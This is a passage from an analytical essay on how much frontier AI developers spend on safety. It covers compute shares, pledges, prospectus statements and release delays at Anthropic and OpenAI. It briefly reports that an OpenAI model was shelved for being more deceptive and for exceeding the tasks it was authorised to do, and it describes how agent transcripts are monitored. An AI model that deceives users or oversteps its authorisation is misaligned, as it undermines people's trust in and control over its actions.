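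Anthropic also says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply. Gan infers that the company turns away paying work to keep chips for research, and so values the research more than the lost revenue, partly because research keeps it ahead of rivals. This is some of the best available evidence that the prize influences how a developer uses its chips, but it doesn't show that Anthropic overestimates the prize.

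Gan's regulator controls a single developer that has no goals of its own, and the model represents rivals only as a deadline. His results therefore show what more safety compute might achieve but don't explain why developers provide so little. They also rest on much the same assumptions as his racing model, including that safety research works fairly well. A regulator that doesn't know how productive safety research will be loses little by committing to a fixed share in advance, but it can lose up to 5.9 percentage points if it doesn't know whether safety work also makes AI more capable.

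### What developers disclose

Anthropic has published one of the few direct figures on safety effort. It estimated that safety accounted for about 6 percent of its research and development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The estimate covers one week and relies on staff's best efforts to label their work. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic also points out that safety research usually needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so the figure doesn't measure its total effort.

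Anthropic spent about $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter. If 73 percent of that went to research and 6 percent of the research share went to safety, safety received about $245 million, or roughly $1 billion a year. This is probably too high for compute, since the 73 percent includes uses other than research, but it leaves out salaries. The newspaper DT Next puts actual safety spending at 0.03 percent of what Jones said could be justified. That would be $90 million if the comparison is with 1 percent of American GDP, and $450 million if it is with 5 percent. Anthropic alone may now spend more than either amount, so the comparison looks out of date, but $1 billion is still only a third of a percent of the $300 billion that makes up 1 percent of GDP.

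Older promises show that a percentage can mislead. In 2023 OpenAI pledged 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to making superintelligent AI safe. If its compute then doubled every six months, 20 percent of the 2023 amount would be little more than 1 percent of the total two years later. In May 2024 OpenAI disbanded the team responsible for the work. That year, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Anthropic's 6 percent is lower, but the figures aren't directly comparable, because a budget also includes salaries and "ethical use" may cover more than Anthropic's definition of safety.

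Publications aren't a much better measure of safety effort. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety? (2026)* set out to compare companies' published research with their reputations for safety, which put Anthropic first and Chinese developers near the bottom. But a company that publishes its safety work and keeps its capability research secret will look more careful than it is. A count of safety staff would also become less informative each year as AI takes over more of the work. Claude led about 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February.

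Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers the use of AI in research, the oversight of AI agents and the division of compute, but not safety staff or total safety spending. The oversight figures show why spending alone wouldn't be enough to judge whether safety effort is adequate. Monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts of agents' work each week, and people review roughly the 50 most urgent. Whether that is plenty or dangerously few depends on how well the systems rank the transcripts.

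Developers could also differ in how they classify work that improves both safety and capability. One might count the whole project as safety and another might count none of it.

Measuring the shortfall requires a target as well as an accurate count of current effort. Jones's targets range from nothing to almost 30 percent of GDP, and Gan's depend on how much customers are willing to lose. The evidence that developers do too little is therefore much stronger than any estimate of the size of the shortfall. Evidence on how much of the shortfall comes from inflated valuations is weaker still, because no developer has published its safety effort alongside the payoff it expected at the time.

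### Delays at OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it after internal tests. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards for alignment, which means doing what people intend, Reuters reported. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. In November, OpenAI said that its stricter requirements were slowing releases.

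This is evidence against the idea that competition overrides every precaution. OpenAI had been gaining on Anthropic, and a new model might have won it more customers. But businesses don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold the model back, much like the travel agencies with their chatbots. The delay was also fairly short, since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. And a company that decides not to sell a model can still use it internally, where some of the greatest dangers could arise.

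Anthropic has also accepted delays. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that the company postponed training a new frontier model while it improved its protection against model theft. A month is a substantial delay when rivals may be only a few months behind. But better security also protects Anthropic's lead, so even a developer that cared only about profit might have waited. Anthropic says in its prospectus that it has delayed releases and limited access to some models so that safety measures could keep up, and warns investors that such measures may reduce its revenue and slow it relative to competitors.

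Statements in a prospectus are hard to interpret. A company lists risks partly to protect itself from lawsuits, so mentioning a possible sacrifice commits it to little. Anthropic's prospectus even warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety, because it wants to look like a normal company to investors. If he is right, the company may be more careful than the prospectus suggests.

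By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company whatever its rivals do, but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. Hosting evaluators costs Anthropic money and gives up some privacy, but doesn't make it fall behind its rivals. A developer could adopt the same policy even if it valued AGI correctly.

Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks whether the people with the power to pause a release would still use it after Anthropic missed a revenue target. Outside shareholders couldn't easily stop a pause, because the founders hold a special class of share that, according to Mowshowitz, lets them largely run the company indefinitely. But Anthropic would still have to pay for computing during a pause. If a delay had set back its sales growth by one month, its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 would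 have been about $2 billion lower, and with the same costs its operating loss would have been $2.6 billion instead of $567 million. Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and could have afforded that, but it might have worried more about falling a month behind its rivals.
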